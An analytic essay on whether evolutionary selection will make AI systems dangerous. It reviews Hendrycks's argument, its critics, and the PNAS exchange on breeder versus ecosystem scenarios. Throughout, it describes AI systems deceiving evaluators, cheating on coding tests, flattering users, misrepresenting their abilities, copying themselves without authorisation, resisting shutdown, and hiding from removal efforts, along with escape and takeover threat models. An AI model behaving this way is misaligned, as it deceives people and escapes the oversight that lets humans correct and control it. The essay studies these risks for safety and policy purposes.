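4. Selfish AI systems that are more capable than people would put them in catastrophic danger.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour, intentional or not, that helps an individual spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. An AI system that takes over a person's job can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything.

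Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story. Some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the weaker instruction have more options, so they usually do better. Companies check their agents' work carefully at first, but after months without having to correct anything, they drop the checks to save money. People are also least likely to switch off the agents they depend on most. As a result, dangerous traits spread even though nobody set out to create them.

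Whether selection favours agents that break rules depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra 20 per job, and getting caught costs 200. Agents that break rules then have an advantage only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Hendrycks mentions fines, but expects competition to keep lowering safety standards.

### Cowen's demand for a formal model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although biology and economics have many such models. Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which an employer who cannot observe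 a worker's effort ties pay to results.

Later models cover the assumption about pleasing people fairly well. In Harris's theory and in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, traits spread when they do well on the selector's measure, and these traits can include deception or cheap wrong answers. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models populations of beliefs, each with a score on alignment tests and a separate true value. In this model, repeated testing can cause deceptive beliefs to take over.

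Ely and Szentes's model of firms comes closest to what Cowen asked for, because it includes consumers and a market equilibrium. It supports Hendrycks's argument to the extent that AI systems are not transparent.

These models are less informative about contracts. Suppose a job succeeds 50% of the time if an AI system makes no effort and 90% of the time if it does, and that effort reduces the system's payoff by 2. A bonus of more than 5 for each success makes effort worthwhile, because effort then raises the expected bonus by more than 0.4 × 5 = 2. But if an idle system can fake results well enough to appear successful 80% of the time, the bonus has to exceed 20, which no employer would pay for a success worth 10. Contracts therefore work only if people can verify results and the AI system wants something that people can withhold.

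None of these models gives a probability of disaster. Cowen also questioned Hendrycks's estimate, which Cowen reported as more than 80%, and nothing in the later work justifies such a figure.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The conditions in Hendrycks's first premise come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet all three because different users need different systems, developers base new systems on old ones, and people adopt some systems more than others. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something from an earlier model if its developers reuse that model's data or design.

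Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet these conditions but consider them a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which an evolving population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. At one extreme are typical animals and plants. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which reproduce but do not vary. The comparison for AI looks roughly like this:

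| | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **New variants** | mostly small, undirected changes | often large changes that designers choose |
| **Inheritance** | from a few parents | from many sources, including competitors |
| **Copying** | very accurate but not perfect | can be exact |
| **What decides which variants spread** | survival and reproduction in an environment | choices by developers, customers and regulators |

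Hendrycks replies to the point about large changes that, however fast AI develops, each version still resembles the one just before it, so selection still applies. This is correct, but it defends only the claim that AI systems evolve, not the predictions about which traits they will evolve. Those predictions are based on animals, which differ from AI systems in every row of the table.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Browsers vary, inherit features and compete, and Google Chrome largely displaced Internet Explorer. But Chrome spread because people found it worked better for them. If AI systems evolve as browsers do, selection may often make them more useful.

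### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row of the table the most important. They compare AI development to animal breeding, which Charles Darwin used to introduce natural selection in *On the Origin of Species*. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

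Domesticated dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to establish that AI systems evolve, but his prediction that they will become selfish depends on a narrower one, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction does not affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits result.

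This objection defeats the general claim that selection makes AI systems selfish. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, it does not show that these systems will be safe. The outcome of breeding depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

### Competition and safety

Hendrycks replies that competition limits which traits developers can select for without falling behind. Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas modern systems learn by themselves and often surprise their makers. Researchers used to talk about designing AI systems and now talk about steering them. At each step, developers gave up some understanding and control in exchange for better performance.

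Boudry and Friederich respond by citing two technologies that became safer despite strong competition. Airlines compete partly on safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety.

These examples show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but aviation had advantages that AI may lack. A plane crash is obvious, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI system that misleads people on behalf of its user may harm strangers who never learn what happened. Nuclear safety owes much to strict regulation, so it is weak evidence about what markets do without such regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far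 more uses than either technology and is hard to understand internally. They respond that neither difference makes selection blind, because breeders produced useful animals and crops for centuries without understanding genetics.

The number of people breeding AI systems also matters. Many people can now modify and copy models whose weights are public. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that this makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous traits, just as independent breeders produced many kinds of dog. That is plausible, but variety also makes it more likely that at least one system will be dangerous. If 1,000 people each modify a model, and each model independently has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 63%. How much this matters depends on whether one dangerous system can do great harm or spread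 by itself.

### Whether AI systems would be selfish

If people lost control of which AI systems reproduce, selfishness would be easier to predict. Hendrycks considers several ways in which evolution produces cooperation among animals and concludes that they would not protect people:

- **Reciprocity.** Animals help others that can return the favour. AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from such an exchange, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens.
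- **Kinship.** Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes. AI systems have more in common with each other than with people, so this would favour cooperation among AI systems.
- **Group selection.** Groups whose members cooperate can displace other groups. But groups made up only of AI systems might do better than groups that include people, and competition between groups can be vicious.
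- **Moral reasoning.** More intelligent systems might discover that harming people is wrong. This protects people only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, if those truths are good for people, and if AI systems act on them.

Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, but the point about kinship is sound because people and AI systems are hardly related. Relying on moral reasoning would also be risky. If each of the three conditions independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 50%.

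The argument about reciprocity leaves out selective breeding. Even if people were of no use to AI systems and reciprocity failed, people could still influence the systems as long as they decided which ones to copy. They could keep the systems that helped them and discard the rest.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that selfishness is the right concern and argues that language models have no motive to dominate or eliminate people. On this account, organisms have drives because they must constantly maintain themselves to stay alive, and natural selection has eliminated those that failed. A language model has no such need, and its goals come from its users' requests. This is a good reason not to assume that current models have animal-like drives, but it does not rule out Hendrycks's prediction that selection could give later systems tendencies that earlier ones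 lacked.

In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao dispute the emphasis on selfishness. One can support the claim in their title with the token market described earlier, where accuracy collapsed. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the resulting agents resembled Hendrycks's selfish ones, although none of them pursued its own interests. Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense can also be harmless if a system spreads best by serving people well. The more useful question is therefore whether the traits that spread are harmful. Proving that AI systems are domesticated or have no drives would not answer it.

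### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is similar to the distinction between domesticated and feral animals, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that AI will stay domesticated.

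One of their examples, as Boudry describes them, is Tierra, a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The programs remained confined to the simulation, but they evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving in that direction, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that people still choose the coding tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. That makes it a breeder scenario, but the agent that got a perfect score by cheating shows that breeders can easily select for something they did not want.

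Müller and colleagues also object that animal breeders mostly select for traits that do not affect control, such as fur colour or milk yield, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could eventually make AI systems harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write software and use the internet has more ways to escape control, whether or not it has any drive to do so.

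Boudry and Friederich also argue against predictions of deception that an AI system hiding selfish aims to pass a test must already have them, so the test cannot explain where they came from. A Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and reversing the trend. They are right that concealment alone does not explain selfishness, but a selfish tendency that first appears for another reason, such as training on human writing, could become more common if evaluators keep failing to detect it.

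### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry set out these objections in a letter to *PNAS* titled *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding can also go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Testing can miss a dangerous flaw that causes frequent failures once a model is widely used. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also had to judge by appearances for thousands of years. But a breeder's mistake usually affected one litter at a time, whereas every copy of a released model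 has the same flaw.

Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI systems could gain influence over people and use it to obtain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry, however, thinks current language models only appear to deceive, because fooling people does not affect a deployed model's future copies. That may be true of a single conversation, but it is less clearly true of a model's whole lineage, since developers and customers choose models partly based on the models' answers.

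Müller and colleagues argue that the threat may be close, citing studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or without authorisation. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, but accepts that truly catastrophic risks may need different treatment.

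The practical disagreement is narrower than the theoretical one. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, and Boudry and Friederich had already agreed that truly Darwinian competition among superintelligent AI systems would be gravely dangerous. The remaining dispute is over how close such competition is and how much regulation ordinary AI development needs in the meantime.

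### If AI systems went feral

Boudry expects some AI systems to eventually reproduce without human control, through an accident or because someone releases them deliberately. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would select for the ones best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and 100 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, which leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. If the survivors double and a second clean-up follows, about 2 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones remain. From then on, the hidden copies double between clean-ups and each clean-up halves them, so the same effort never eliminates them. But if the defenders learn to find 60% of the hidden copies instead of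 half, the number of hidden copies starts to fall.

Boudry expects a contest between feral AI systems and pursuers aided by domesticated AI. The struggle against computer viruses has lasted for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI systems depend on people for repairs or other needs. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that feral AI systems would face intelligent opponents.

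Hendrycks thinks people would be at a severe disadvantage in such a contest. If an AI system thought a million times as fast as a person, every second would give it the equivalent of 11 days to plan its next move. But domesticated AI systems could be just as fast, so the result might depend more on which side had more computing power and how reliably the domesticated systems stayed loyal.

### Selection already under way

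Actual decisions about AI models give some evidence of how well breeding works. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

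This looks like domestication, since a company found traits it did not want and stopped a model from spreading, despite strong commercial reasons to release it. That counts against the claim that competition always overrides developers' intentions. The case also shows that unwanted traits can appear without anyone choosing them, and the company could act only on what its tests detected. The strength of the selection also depends on what the company did with the rejected model. If a developer builds its next model on a rejected one, the rejected model still has a descendant, and progress depends on how well the developer corrects the inherited faults.

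Caution may also lose developers business. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Suppose that cautious developers start with half of the market, and that their business shrinks by 2% a month relative to that of their less cautious competitors. Their share would fall to 44% after a year and 33% after three. But it would grow if customers or regulators punished unsafe releases enough to reverse the difference. Hendrycks's premise about competition therefore depends on whether companies that withhold unsafe models lose business to those that release them, which can be measured.

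Commercial pressure can also favour traits that nobody chose. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that models trained on human approval would learn to tell people what they wanted to hear. Pilgrim and colleagues cite later research that found models doing this, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. They also describe a study by El and Zou (2025) in which models trained to compete for an audience's approval behaved more harmfully. In another, by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents that competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

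These results support the weaker half of Hendrycks's argument, that competition can produce harmful behaviour without anyone intending it, but they do not show AI systems escaping human selection. In each case, systems were rewarded for winning approval from people or other evaluators, and harmful behaviour was a good way to win it. Boudry would call this bad breeding. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is also pushing companies toward better alignment, since newer models do better on alignment tests. In Eicher's model, however, good scores can spread without good behaviour.

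### Telling domestication from Darwinian competition

A harmful trait can spread in either a breeder or an ecosystem scenario, so its spread alone does not show which one is happening. It would be more informative to know how much an AI system's success depends on people choosing to copy it or keep it running.

Suppose some AI agents comply with attempts to shut them down and others resist. For each agent running now, the table gives the average number running a month later, with separate figures for agents that people have and have not authorised.

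| | Authorised | Unauthorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliant agents** | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Resistant agents, copying themselves rarely** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Resistant agents, copying themselves often** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

People prefer compliant agents in every case. If resistant agents rarely copy themselves, human selection makes them less common. Once the unauthorised number exceeds 0.4, domestication fails, and resistant agents become more common despite people's preferences. Above 1, they are fully feral and would keep multiplying even if people stopped copying them.

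Changing the selection criteria would provide another test. If flattery spreads because customers reward it, it should decline when developers measure and penalise it. If a trait keeps spreading after everyone who controls copying starts selecting against it, human choice no longer explains its success. Researchers would have to measure the trait in ordinary use, because a model might learn to behave differently only when someone tests it.

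Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting its own instructions;
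- whether rewards, market performance or the need to avoid removal make some versions more successful than others;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Rana and Singh also propose clear, specific limits, such as forbidding AI systems to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, but they do not say how much of each property would be too much. Many ordinary AI agents already have several of the properties to some degree. A count of unauthorised copies, like the one in the table, would help show when the combination had become dangerous.

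Such a count would require knowing where each AI system came from. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, covering prompts, memories, tools and combined models. Without these records, an investigator who found an unauthorised copy could not easily tell whether a person had made it or it came from a line of AI systems that had been reproducing on their own.
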